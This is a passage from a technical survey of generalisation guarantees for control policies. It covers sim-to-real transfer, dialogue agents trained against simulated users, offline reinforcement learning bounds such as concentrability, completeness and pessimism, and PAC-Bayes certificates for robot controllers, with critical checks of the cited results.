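The abstract's improvement of 52.8 percentage points is over the weakest simulator. The improvement over the best one is 6.4 points, and IsaacSim and Genesis together did slightly worse than Genesis alone. Mixing simulators helped more clearly in other tests. When IsaacGym was the unfamiliar simulator, success was 4.3% with Genesis alone, 14.3% with IsaacSim alone and 40.0% with both. The team also ran policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and report success in every case, but they give no trial counts, and these policies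 had parameter randomisation as well.

### A gap that depends on state and action

A single number ζ for the whole environment has to cover the worst state. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate a limit g(s, a) that can vary. Their source is a simple mathematical model with next state m(s, a), and their target is a detailed simulator with random noise. For each coordinate of the state, they seek a function g with

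|E[next state in the simulator] − m(s, a)| ≤ g(s, a).

The method places a grid over the state space and runs the simulator 1,000 times for each grid state and each action from a finite list. An optimiser then finds a function just large enough to bound the average differences between the simulator and the simple model. The method adds one margin for the distance to the nearest grid point, calculated with Lipschitz constants, and another for using only 1,000 runs. The total is the bound g. A controller that works for every disturbance up to g in the simple model will keep the expected path in the simulator within its specification. The paper's controllers come from searching a discretised model, not from a neural network.

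In the main experiment, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal between obstacles. An earlier controller by the same team, which assumed a simulator without noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one start state. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from that state.

Sangeerth and colleagues attach a guarantee with 95.95% confidence to this result, but it concerns only the average next state, so individual runs can still collide. The confidence comes from applying Chebyshev's inequality to one state and action at a time, with no correction for the many that a run passes through. The reported gap in position is also puzzling, at about 0.112 per step of 0.01 seconds, because the robot can move at most 0.01 in that time. Putting the paper's own constants into its formula gives about 0.022, which is still about twice the possible movement, and no controller could withstand a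 worst-case disturbance of that size at every step. Most importantly for deployment, the theorem compares a model with a simulator, so extending the guarantee to a physical robot requires assuming that the simulator is accurate.

### Simulated users

The simulation lemma applies to any environment, including a person in conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, study dialogue agents that learn by talking to a language model in the role of the user. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the agent's message, and the transition is the user's reply. Let δ_t be the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, between the replies of the real and the simulated user at turn t, averaged over real conversations. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, then

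|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ_t (H − t)·δ_t, for t = 0 to H−1.

If the error per round is a constant δ, the bound grows in proportion to H², as it does for behaviour cloning. For seven rounds and δ = 0.1, the bound is 2.8·R_max.

In the paper's own tasks, however, the agent receives a single score between 0 and 1 at the end. The gap then cannot exceed the total variation between the two distributions of whole conversations, which is at most ½·Σ_t δ_t. This bound is 0.35 in the example and grows linearly with the number of turns, whereas the quadratic bound would be vacuous there.

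The team compared training a 4-billion-parameter agent on fixed conversation logs with training it on two simulated users, one that only followed a prompt and one that they had fine-tuned on recorded conversations. The agent tutored a student through mathematics problems or edited a document on request. For the editing task, BLEU measured how much the edited text overlapped with a reference.

| Training | Mathematics, accuracy | Editing, BLEU |
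|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed conversation logs | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Prompted user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned user | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The clearest sign of a harmful shift is in editing, where training against the prompted user left the agent worse than no training. The fine-tuned user's advantage over fixed logs in editing was 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

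A larger language model played the user in these tests, and no humans took part. The fine-tuned user was trained on conversations with that same model. The experiment therefore shows that an agent does better when its simulated user resembles the user it will meet, as the theorem suggests. The team did not measure δ_t for either the larger model or people.

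## Value functions learned from logged data

When there is no simulator, *offline reinforcement learning* can train a new policy from a log of what an earlier controller or human operator did, without further runs. The source S is the distribution of logged states and actions, and the target is the new policy's occupancy, which is unknown until training ends. An imitator faces a similar shift but only has to copy the logged behaviour. An offline learner tries to improve on that behaviour, so it has to estimate the value of actions that are rare in the log.

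### Fitted Q-iteration

Many offline methods estimate Q*, the value function of the best policy π*. It satisfies Q* = BQ*, where B is the *Bellman operator*:

(Bf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max_a′ f(s′, a′) ].

Bf values an action by its reward plus the discounted value, according to f, of the best action in the next state.

*Fitted Q-iteration* repeatedly applies an approximation of this operator. It starts from any function f_0 in a class F. In round k it gives each logged transition (s, a, r, s′) the label r + γ · max_a′ f_(k−1)(s′, a′), then fits f_k to these labels by least squares. The final policy takes the action with the highest value under the last fitted function. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) points out that the deep Q-network approximates this procedure when it trains on stored data and updates its labels slowly.

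The labels are noisy because the next state is random, but their average for a given state and action is Bf_(k−1). Each round is therefore an ordinary regression problem on the source distribution.

An alternative to fitting in rounds is to search directly for the f that best matches its own labels. However, the expected squared mismatch is the squared Bellman error, (f − Bf)², plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or to one worth 100. At γ = 0.99, the variance term for this action is about 2,450 under the correct value function, but zero under a function that assigns 50 to both states. Chen and Jiang remove this term by estimating the variance with a second function class, but that class must contain Bf for every f in F.

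### From regression error to lost return

Suppose the regression error in every round k satisfies ‖f_k − Bf_(k−1)‖_S ≤ ε, where ‖g‖_S is the root-mean-square size of g on the source distribution. To turn this into a statement about the new policy, we need to know how much larger the error could be in the states the policy visits.

A distribution ν of states and actions is reachable if some policy, possibly one that changes its rule from step to step, produces ν at some step. The *concentrability* C is the largest density ratio ν(s, a)/S(s, a) over all reachable ν and all states and actions. Munos introduced the original version in 2003, and he and Szepesvári used the idea in 2008 to prove finite-sample bounds. Chen and Jiang use this simplified definition, which gives E_ν[g²] ≤ C · E_S[g²], and so ‖g‖_ν ≤ √C · ‖g‖_S.

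Let e_k be the largest value of ‖f_k − Q*‖_ν over all reachable ν. Because Q* = BQ*, we can write

f_k − Q* = (f_k − Bf_(k−1)) + (Bf_(k−1) − BQ*).

The first bracket contributes at most √C·ε. The second is γ times an average difference between two maxima in the next state. Two maxima can't differ by more than the functions themselves do at one of the two maximising actions. Some policy could take that action there, so the resulting distribution is again reachable. Hence

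e_k ≤ √C·ε + γ·e_(k−1), and so e_k ≤ √C·ε/(1−γ) + γ^k·e_0.

The new policy π prefers its own action to that of π* because f_k rates it at least as highly. The true value it gives up in a state is therefore at most the sum of the errors of f_k at those two actions, which averages at most 2e_k over the states that π visits. Adding this up over a discounted run gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 2√C·ε/(1−γ)² + 2γ^k·e_0/(1−γ).

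One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from errors carried from round to round, and the other comes from the steps of the run. Concentrability appears only once because the proof measures each round's error directly in the states where that error matters.

With γ = 0.99, C = 16 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 80. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the guarantee is almost vacuous even though the error is only one part in 100,000 of the range of values. Reducing the first term to 1 requires ε = 0.0000125. The second term is less of a problem, since it drops below 1 after 986 rounds.

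For a finite class, Chen and Jiang show that losing at most a share α of the largest possible return takes a number of transitions of order

C · ln(|F|/δ) / ( α²·(1−γ)⁴ ).

For C = 16, 1,000 candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this is about 1.6 trillion, apart from a constant.

### What the assumptions require

The sample bound assumes that F satisfies *completeness*, which means that Bf belongs to F for every f in F. Without completeness, F may contain no good approximation to the regression target in some round, and ε then stays above a fixed positive level however long the log is. Completeness is stronger than *realizability*, which requires only that F contains Q*.

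A larger network is not automatically safer in this theory, because adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, although it never harms realizability. For example, the class that contains only Q* is complete, since BQ* = Q*. Adding the zero function breaks completeness, because the Bellman operator B maps it to the reward function r, which is not in the class. Adding r then creates the need for Br, and so on.

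Concentrability also restricts the environment. Suppose a policy makes 20 binary choices and each sequence of choices leads to a different final state. There are then 2^20 possible final states, and for each one there is a policy that reaches it with certainty. Any log must give at least one of these states a probability of 2^(−20) or less, which makes C at least a million. Chen and Jiang proved that if nothing restricts the dynamics, the number of samples needed is not polynomial even with the most favourable log. Random disturbances help because they stop any policy from concentrating on a few states.

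The definition also counts policies that nobody would want to use. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between two slot machines, where 99.9% of the logged plays are on the good machine and 0.1% are on the bad one. Finding a good policy from this log should be easy, but C is 1,000 because one of the possible policies always plays the bad machine.

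### Coverage for smooth functions

A density ratio does not depend on how smooth the value functions are. Long and Han (2021), in *Perturbational Complexity by Distribution Mismatch*, propose a measure of coverage that does. Their functions come from the kernel sets used for the maximum mean discrepancy. A good regression on the source could leave as its error any function g with norm at most 1 and ‖g‖_S ≤ ε, where S is the sampling distribution. The *perturbation response* is the largest value of |E_ν[g]| over all such g and all reachable distributions ν. The *perturbational complexity* Δ(ε) is the smallest response over all choices of S.

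If concentrability is C, the response is at most √C·ε, but it can stay small even when C is infinite. In the pad example, C is infinite because the log contains only starts at 0 m and the target only starts at 0.1 m. With a kernel 1 m wide, the maximum mean discrepancy between the two distributions is 0.1. The mean of a function of norm 1 therefore differs by at most 0.1 between them, and the response is at most ε + 0.1.

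Long and Han prove that any algorithm given n queries to a simulator will, on some problem in the family, misjudge the best possible return by at least Δ(1/√n)/3 with probability at least ¼. Fitted Q-iteration falls short of the best possible return by at most a constant times H³·Δ(1/√n), up to a logarithmic factor. This upper bound does not exactly match the lower bound, because it requires about H·n² samples rather than n. It also assumes that the Bellman operator raises a function's norm by at most 1, a form of completeness.

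The learner in these theorems may query the simulator at any state and action. A fixed log gives it less freedom, so the lower bound still applies. The upper bound holds only if the log follows a good sampling distribution. Long and Han also construct problems with known transitions, rewards in a kernel set and finitely many actions, where the number of samples needed grows very rapidly with the dimension. The error rate of ordinary regression in such a set does not depend on the dimension. The extra difficulty comes from not knowing in advance which distribution the final policy will produce.

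### Pessimism and the comparison policy

For the two slot machines, it should be enough that the log covers the good one. *Single-policy concentrability* measures this coverage as the largest density ratio ρ_π(s, a)/S(s, a) for one comparison policy, which might be the best policy or the best one that the log covers. In the example it is 1.001 instead of 1,000.

Fitted Q-iteration can't make use of this, because its maximum over actions favours whichever action the network happens to overrate, and errors are largest where data are scarce. *Pessimistic* methods instead choose the policy with the best guaranteed return. Let B_π be the Bellman operator with the next action chosen by π rather than by a maximum. For each policy π, let L(π) be the lowest start value assigned by any function f in F with ‖f − B_π f‖_S ≤ ε. If F contains Q^π, that function qualifies, since its Bellman error is 0,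 and so L(π) ≤ J(π). Now choose the policy π̂ with the highest L. For any comparison policy π_c,

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π_c) − L(π_c) ≤ √C_c·ε/(1−γ),

where C_c is the single-policy concentrability of π_c. The last step adds up the Bellman errors along a run of π_c, in the same way as the simulation lemma adds up model errors. How well the log covers π̂ itself doesn't matter, because L(π̂) is already a lower limit on its return.

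With C_c = 16, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.4 instead of 80. Most of this improvement comes from requiring one function to be consistent with itself rather than chaining many regressions, which saves a factor of 1/(1−γ). But ε must now also include the error in estimating Bellman errors from the log, for all policies and functions at once. These estimates have the same variance problem as before, and removing it again requires a form of completeness. Choosing the policy also requires solving a maximisation with a minimisation inside it, which is hard for large networks.

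### Rates for deep networks

The bounds above treat F as a finite class or a kernel set. For deep networks, theorists usually assume that the value functions are smooth, then work out how large a network and how long a log are needed to approximate them. Smoothness also makes completeness more plausible. Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, citing a 2020 analysis of deep Q-learning by Fan and co-authors, that completeness holds if rewards and values belong to smooth classes. The network then only has to approximate the smooth class, rather than contain every Bellman image exactly. For a robot, smoothness rules out jumps such as those at contact or in a crash penalty.

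A function has smoothness ζ, roughly, if it has ζ bounded derivatives. To see how smoothness and dimension determine the rate, cut the d-dimensional cube of states and actions into cells of width h. Within a cell, a polynomial can match the function to within about h^ζ. Each cell contains about n·h^d of the n examples, so noise adds an error of about 1/√(n·h^d). The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(d+2ζ)), and the total is then of order

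n^( −ζ/(d+2ζ) ).

No method can improve on this rate for regression in general. At this rate, halving the error takes 2^(2 + d/ζ) times as much data.

| Dimension d of state and action | Data needed to halve the error, ζ = 2 | ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 times | 7 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 23 times |
| 23 | 11,600 times | 215 times |

The last row is for the simulated walker from the imitation experiments. The bound then still multiplies the regression error by √C and the powers of 1/(1−γ).

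Fan and co-authors assumed full coverage, meaning that the log covers every policy, and so did Nguyen-Tang and co-authors, who in 2022 bounded the error of deep ReLU networks both for evaluating a given policy and for finding a good one. Wu and colleagues list the full coverage and the dependence on dimension as the two main weaknesses of the 2022 result. Their own analysis combines deep networks with pessimism. It also allows successive log entries to depend on each other, provided that this dependence fades exponentially with time. Their bound is

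C_1 · r_max · d^(s+ζ/2) · n^(−ζ/(d+2ζ)) · (ln n)^(2+1/η) + C_2·√ε,

for ζ above 1, where s is the largest whole number below ζ, η describes how fast the dependence fades, and ε is the squared Bellman error that the pessimistic method tolerates.

Dependent data thus add only a logarithmic factor to the bound, but that factor can be large. For the walker with ζ = 2, η = 1 and a million transitions, the power of n equals 0.36, the power of d equals 529, and the logarithmic factor is about 2,600. Their product is about 500,000, so the bound is vacuous unless C_1 is tiny. Wu and colleagues describe the decrease with sample size as exponential, but the formula gives a slow power law.

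The theorem bounds the shortfall in the pessimistic objective rather than in the return. Its constants depend on the concentrability of both the learned policy and policies close to the best one. An engineer can't know the learned policy's concentrability before training, so the result needs more than coverage of a single comparison policy.

The exponent improves if the data or the value function has hidden structure. If the states and actions lie on a low-dimensional set, a multiple of that set's dimension replaces d. For the drone's depth images in an unchanging courtyard, that dimension would be six plus the number of commands, and a multiple of this sum would replace a d of more than 20,000. If the value function is a composition of functions that each take few inputs, the largest number of inputs to any one of them replaces d. Either kind of structure has to be assumed, and the assumption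 can't be checked from the bound, because its constants are unknown.

### Pooling logs from several tasks

A team with logs from several related tasks could train one network on all of them. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, study fitted Q-iteration in which m tasks share a set of learned features and each task has its own final linear layer. With n transitions per task, they state an error of order

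H²·C·√( ln|F| / (n·m) ),

plus a smaller term and an approximation error.

The proof does not establish this growth with the horizon. It bounds the error at one step by a local error plus √C times the error at the next step, so after H steps the local error is multiplied by 1 + √C + … + (√C)^(H−1). The paper replaces this sum with H·√C, which is too small when C exceeds 1 and the horizon is long. For C = 16 and H = 10, the sum is 349,525, while H·√C is 40. The argument earlier in this section would avoid the repeated factor by measuring all errors under reachable distributions, and would give a coefficient of H·√C.

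The benefit of pooling is also smaller than 1/√(n·m) suggests. The class F consists of one feature map and m final layers, so ln|F| grows with m. Dividing by n·m leaves

ln(number of feature maps)/(n·m) + ln(number of final layers)/n.

Suppose the two logarithms are 10,000 and 50, with 1,000 transitions per task. The total is 10.05 for a single task and 0.15 for 100 tasks, but it stays above 0.05 however many tasks are pooled. Pooling helps to learn what the tasks have in common, but each final layer still has to be learned from its own task's logged data.

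In experiments on artificial tasks built to fit the assumptions, the error fell with more tasks and more data. When Kausthubh and Bharadwaj added a rapidly oscillating reward that the shared features could not represent, the error fell at first and then levelled off whatever the sample size, as expected when completeness fails.

### Coverage and realizability are not enough

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that concentrability and realizability are not enough for an algorithm to succeed without completeness, but they could not prove it.

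Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved the first strong negative result in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, using a different notion of coverage. They assume that the value function of every policy is linear in d known features, and that the log covers all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, the number of samples linear regression needs for a single step is only polynomial in d. For H steps, they prove that estimating the value of a given policy can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, which is about 95 trillion for ten features and 20 steps.

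Errors can grow this way because regression combines its estimates for logged states to estimate the value of a new one. Suppose the log contains m states whose features are the m coordinate directions, and the policy visits a state whose feature vector is (1, …, 1)/√m, which also has length 1. If the estimates for all m logged states are too high by ε, the estimate for the new state is too high by √m·ε. If all the logged states one step earlier lead to this new state, the error grows by another factor of √m, and it keeps growing by that factor at each earlier step where the same structure repeats.

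In that setting the log covers the features but not the states, so concentrability can fail. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) settled the conjecture itself in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For any number of states N ≥ 9, they construct a family of problems with two actions and only two candidate value functions. Concentrability is at most 16, and the candidates include the value function of every policy, not only of the best one. Even so, any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times N^(1/3) samples loses a constant share of the largest possible return on some problem in the family. With a trillion states, that is on the order of 10,000 samples. In a continuous state space N has no limit, so no finite log suffices in the worst case.

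The cause is *over-coverage*, which means that the log contains states that no policy can reach. The following three-step example works on the same principle. A drone can stop at once and earn 0.5, or enter one of N corridors. Coin tosses have decided which corridors are open, and a drone that enters ends up in a random open one. The log nevertheless includes flights from all corridors, perhaps because an operator carried the drone into the closed ones by hand. A corridor leads to a goal worth 1, to a crash worth 0, or to a side room. Only closed corridors lead to the side room, so no policy can reach it, and the log contains no record of what it is worth. There are two possible worlds:

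| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Open corridor: goal, crash, side room | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Closed corridor: goal, crash, side room | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0, 0.8 |
| Average over all logged corridors | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Value of the side room | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Value of every corridor, open or closed | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Entering is right in World A and wrong in World B. The candidates include a correct value function for each world, so realizability holds. If the log comes in equal thirds from the start, the corridors, and the goal and crash states, concentrability is only 6. But the averages in the log are identical in the two worlds. A record of entering shows that some corridor is open, and a record from a corridor shows where it led, but combining them is informative only if both concern the same corridor. With a trillion corridors and 10,000 logged transitions,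 the chance that the log contains such a pair is about 1 in 90,000.

Few real logs contain states that no policy can reach, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for logs collected by running policies. The number of samples required is then at least a constant times the smallest of N^(1/3)/(ln N)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is an upper limit on concentrability of at least 64. The construction uses a weaker form of over-coverage, in which the log often contains states that are rarely reached at other time steps. The bound is weak for well-covered problems, since 2^(C/32) is only 4 at C = 64, compared with about a million at C = 640.

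### Grouped states and whole trajectories

The second theorem covers only logs of transitions from the first two steps of a run, but real logs usually contain whole trajectories. Whole trajectories would solve the problem in the corridor example, because every flight that entered from the start would also show where its open corridor led.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that whole trajectories do not help in general. Their result applies to evaluating a given policy when the function class contains its value function but is not complete. In a large state space, almost every state appears in the log at most once, so if all candidate functions give two states the same values, the learner can do no better than treat them as one. This produces a smaller, grouped model whose transitions are averages over the log. The *aggregated concentrability*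 compares the states that the policy would visit in the grouped model with those in the log.

In the corridor example, all corridors form one group because each candidate assigns them the same value. In the grouped model, a drone that enters moves to the side room with probability 0.4, although this never happens in reality. The log has no data from the side room, so the aggregated concentrability is infinite, while the ordinary concentrability is 6. If a tenth of the log came from the side room, its ratio would be 4, and the rewards recorded there would show which world is real.

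Jia and colleagues show that this aggregated coefficient gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case number of samples. They construct problems with two actions and a log generated by a single policy where ordinary concentrability is of order H³ but the aggregated coefficient grows exponentially with H. They also show how to convert any problem that is hard with separately drawn transitions into one that is hard with whole trajectories. A trajectory directly shows a policy's return only if the logged actions match that policy's at every step. If the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a match over 20 steps happens about once in a million runs.

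The theorem does not cover the search for a good policy. It is also a worst-case result, and an engineer may have good reason to believe that states with the same value behave alike. But it shows that a natural-looking log is not enough by itself to replace completeness.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantees

Concentrability and realizability together are not enough for learning with a polynomial number of samples, so every positive result strengthens one of these assumptions. The table lists the main combinations that are enough.

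| Approach | What the log must cover | What the function classes must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | The distributions of all policies | Bf for every f in F |
| Pessimism over value functions | One comparison policy | B_π f for every f in F and every policy π |
| Grouping states by estimated value | The next states from every state and action | Q* |
| Density ratios with a penalty | One good policy | That policy's density ratio and a matching value function |
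| Learning a model of the environment | One comparison policy, if pessimistic | The true transitions and rewards |

The third approach, from Xie and Jiang (2021), requires *pushforward concentrability*, which means that the probability of moving to any next state, from any state and action, is at most a fixed multiple of that state's frequency in the log. The corridor example violates this condition because a closed corridor leads to the side room with probability 0.8, and the side room never appears in the log.

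The other approaches rule out the example by the size of the function classes they need. The transitions, the density ratios and the Bellman images of the wrong candidate all depend on which corridors are open, so a class that covers every possibility needs about 2^N functions. The logarithm of that number is about 0.69·N, so the sample bound grows with the number of states and no longer contradicts the lower bound.

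*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) developed the density-ratio approach, which has the mildest requirements of those in the table. The method learns the density ratio w(s, a) between a policy's occupancy and the log, together with a value function that enforces consistency between successive states. The final policy takes logged actions in proportion to their frequency times w. A penalty keeps the occupancy close to the log.

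The proof requires the penalty. Suppose the first action leads either to state X, which the log covers, or to state Y, where one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns nothing, but the log doesn't contain enough information to tell which. An optimal policy could earn 1 from either state, so the correct value function assigns X and Y the same value. Without the penalty, the algorithm may choose Y even with unlimited data, and then has no basis for choosing between the two actions there. The penalty favours X. However, the simplest guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy under the penalised objective, which may earn less than the true optimum.

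If the log contains only mediocre behaviour, all of the methods with single-policy coverage guarantee only a result close to the best policy that the log covers. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian alternative. They train an ensemble of models on the log, treat it as a probability distribution over possible environments, and look for a policy with memory that does well on average across them.

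The simplest example has two slot machines. The log covers only one of them, which has a success rate of 0.5. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always plays that machine. The Bayesian policy tries the other machine for a few rounds and then commits to the better one. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic policy if the unknown machine is bad and much better if it is good.

In larger tasks, a value function trained without a penalty can overrate unfamiliar actions. Ni and colleagues counter this with simulated runs of 64 to 512 steps, which stop early if the ensemble's models disagree too much. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the weight of the last state's estimated value to 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512, so overrating that state has little effect after a long run. The theory of learned simulators favours short branches because model errors accumulate, which the disagreement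 threshold is meant to limit. On 33 benchmark datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. Its advantage was clearest on low-quality datasets.

This approach aims for a good average over the ensemble rather than a worst-case guarantee, so it does not contradict the lower bounds. But the models can agree and all be wrong, as SPiDR's randomised simulators can, and a drone in flight may then try a dangerous manoeuvre that is not in the logged data.

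## PAC-Bayes and worst-case bounds for controllers

Bounds for simulators and logged data depend on quantities that engineers can rarely compute, such as concentrability or the Lipschitz constant of a value function. PAC-Bayes bounds for controllers avoid these quantities by treating each whole run as a single test, and have given usable values for real robots. The basic versions cover only the sampling gap. Newer versions add a worst-case term that covers every target distribution within a chosen distance of the source.

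### One environment, one sample

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) assumes n training environments drawn independently from an unknown distribution S. An environment is everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as the positions of obstacles, gusts of wind or the object to grasp. The environment and the policy together determine the run and its cost, which lies between 0 and 1. The environment thus corresponds to an image in classification, and the cost corresponds to the classification error, so the PAC-Bayes inequality for classifiers applies unchanged to randomised controllers.

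The theorem counts each run as one sample, however many steps it has, so it needs no assumptions about the dynamics. The cost can jump from 0 to 1 at a collision, and errors may compound, because the recorded cost of each run already includes their effect. Sensor noise within a run doesn't loosen the bound. The proof treats the noise as part of the random draw of the policy, and since it has the same distribution under the prior and the posterior, it adds nothing to the KL divergence. But the method needs a simulator, or a robot that can safely fail, to measure the cost of any candidate policy in every training environment.

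Training minimises the bound, which is the average training cost plus the square-root term. In the simplest example, a simulated wheeled robot drives among 20 to 40 cylinders and steers by a weighted sum of inverse distances to whatever its sensor detects. There are 50 candidate sets of weights, and the prior gives each a probability of 1/50. The KL divergence of any posterior from this prior is at most ln 50, or 3.9, so with 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01 the square-root term is at most 0.08. Finding the best posterior is a convex problem that a standard solver can handle.

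The square-root form of the bound is convenient for training, but the final certificate uses a tighter form of the same inequality, which limits the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with the training and true failure rates. For a training failure rate of 0.08 and the largest possible KL between posterior and prior, 3.9, the square-root form bounds the true failure rate at 0.160 and the tighter form at 0.130. In the experiment, the certified failure rate was 0.178 with 100 environments, 0.121 with 1,000 and 0.096 with 10,000, while the true rate stayed between 0.083 and 0.088.

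For neural networks, training follows Dziugaite and Roy in using gradient descent to adjust the mean and variance of each weight. A cost of 1 for failure and 0 for success has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute, and only the certificate uses the original cost. In a simulated grasping task, the substitute was the difference between the network's grasp and the most robust of 750 grasps tried on each object. The image-processing layers came from an existing network and stayed fixed, so the KL divergence covered only the last three layers.

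### Priors from demonstrations

A better prior needs less adjustment during training. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, learn the prior from human demonstrations. They first train a network that takes an observation and a random vector z of five or ten dimensions, and outputs an action. Different values of z reproduce different ways of doing the task, such as gripping a mug at different points on its rim. They then freeze the network and use new environments to adjust only the distribution of z. The demonstrations affect only the prior, so they can come from a different distribution than these environments.

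With 500 mugs, the certified failure rate was 0.070 at 99% confidence. The square-root form could not have certified a rate this low, because it gives 0.092 even with no training failures and a KL of 0. If the failure rate in training was close to the 0.016 measured on new mugs, the tighter form implies a KL of less than 8, compared with 5,144 for Dziugaite and Roy's digit classifier.

The table lists the main results of both teams, with several runs on a real robot added together.

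| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | New simulated environments | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone avoiding cylinders | 1,000 | 88.6% | | 18 of 20 |
| Grasping varied objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% | |
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | |

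In simulation, the measured rates exceed the guarantees by 5 to 11 percentage points, so these bounds are far tighter than most of those in earlier sections. The theorem does not cover the real robots, because the training environments all came from a simulator. In the easy box task, two of the three runs on the real arm fell below the guarantee, with 12 and 13 successes out of 15. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics caused the shortfall. It could also be chance, since the three runs had 39 successes in 45 trials and the guaranteed rate would give about 40 on average. The drone's 18 successes in 20 flights are equally weak evidence that the guarantee holds on hardware, since they are compatible with any true rate from about 68% to 99%.

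The guarantee is also an average over environments and random draws of the policy. A certified failure rate of 7% allows a policy that fails 7% of the time on each mug, or one that always fails on 7% of mugs.

Later work applies the method to larger policies, sometimes with a different loss. *PAC-DP* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound for diffusion policies and uses it as the training objective. On simulated tasks and a real robot arm, the resulting policies succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies, especially with little data. However, the bound covers only the imitation loss used in training, not the success rate when the policy runs on its own.

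### Controllers that are stable for every weight

A controller drawn at random from a posterior could make the system unstable. Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, rule this out through the structure of the network. They assume that the dynamics are known and that the system is stable by itself, or that a simple controller has already stabilised it. At each step, the controller subtracts the model's predicted state from the observed state to recover the disturbance. A neural network then turns the sequence of disturbances into an action.

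Stability here means that a disturbance sequence of finite total size produces states and actions of finite total size. When the model is exact, the closed loop is stable if and only if the network is stable in the same sense. Some architectures are stable for all weights, so every controller drawn from the posterior is stable, and training needs no stability constraint.

A sample is now one whole sequence of disturbances. The team also wanted a guarantee for the single controller that they would deploy, rather than for an average over the posterior. For costs between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0 fixed in advance, a controller π drawn from Q satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

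ε_S(π) ≤ ε̂_S(π) + (1/λ) · [ ln( Q(π)/P(π) ) + ln(1/δ) ] + λ/(8n).

The probability now covers the draw of the controller as well as the data. On average, this bound is smallest for the posterior that weights each controller's prior probability by exp(−λ·ε̂_S(π)). The recommended λ is √(8n·ln(1/δ)), which is about 24 for n = 32 and δ = 0.1. The terms that do not involve Q or P then total 0.19.

Control costs are often unbounded, so Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues pass them through a function that is nearly linear for small costs and levels off at 1. The certificate applies to this transformed cost, which is almost the same for a bad run as for a disastrous one.

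In the main experiment, two simulated robots had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting each other or the walls. The controllers had about 900 parameters, and the data consisted of 32 random starting disturbances. With one of the two architectures, ordinary training led to collisions in 4.6% of new runs, compared with 0.7% to 0.9% for the PAC-Bayes controllers. The other architecture gave similar averages, but the results of ordinary training varied so much between repetitions that the difference is less certain.

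The certificates were much weaker than this performance. With a simple prior, the bound exceeded 1 for all sample sizes up to 128. Learning a prior from part of the data and computing the bound on the rest brought it below 1, even with four disturbance sequences in total. With four sequences, the margin is still at least 0.54 at δ = 0.1, while the measured costs in the main experiment were below 0.1.

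The robots are stable for every choice of weights, and they stay stable if the disturbances in deployment come from a different distribution from those in training, but their average cost can then exceed the bound.

### The same penalty for every controller

Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to targets T with KL(T‖S) ≤ B. The change-of-distribution inequality from the PAC-Bayes proof, applied to environments instead of weights, gives

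ε_T(Q) ≤ B + ln E_S[ exp(cost) ].

If the cost is 1 for failure and 0 for success, the expectation equals 1 + (e−1)·ε_S(Q). An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound can then replace the unknown source error ε_S(Q). The same approach works for any φ-divergence (also called an f-divergence).

The team tested this with the wheeled robot. The training distribution favoured thin cylinders, whereas the target distribution made all radii between 0.1 m and 1.1 m equally likely, so the mean radius was 11 cm larger in the target. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819.

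| Training environments | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified failure rate on the source | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.066 |
| Certified failure rate on any target within the KL limit | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.197 | 0.185 |
| Measured failure rate on the target | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

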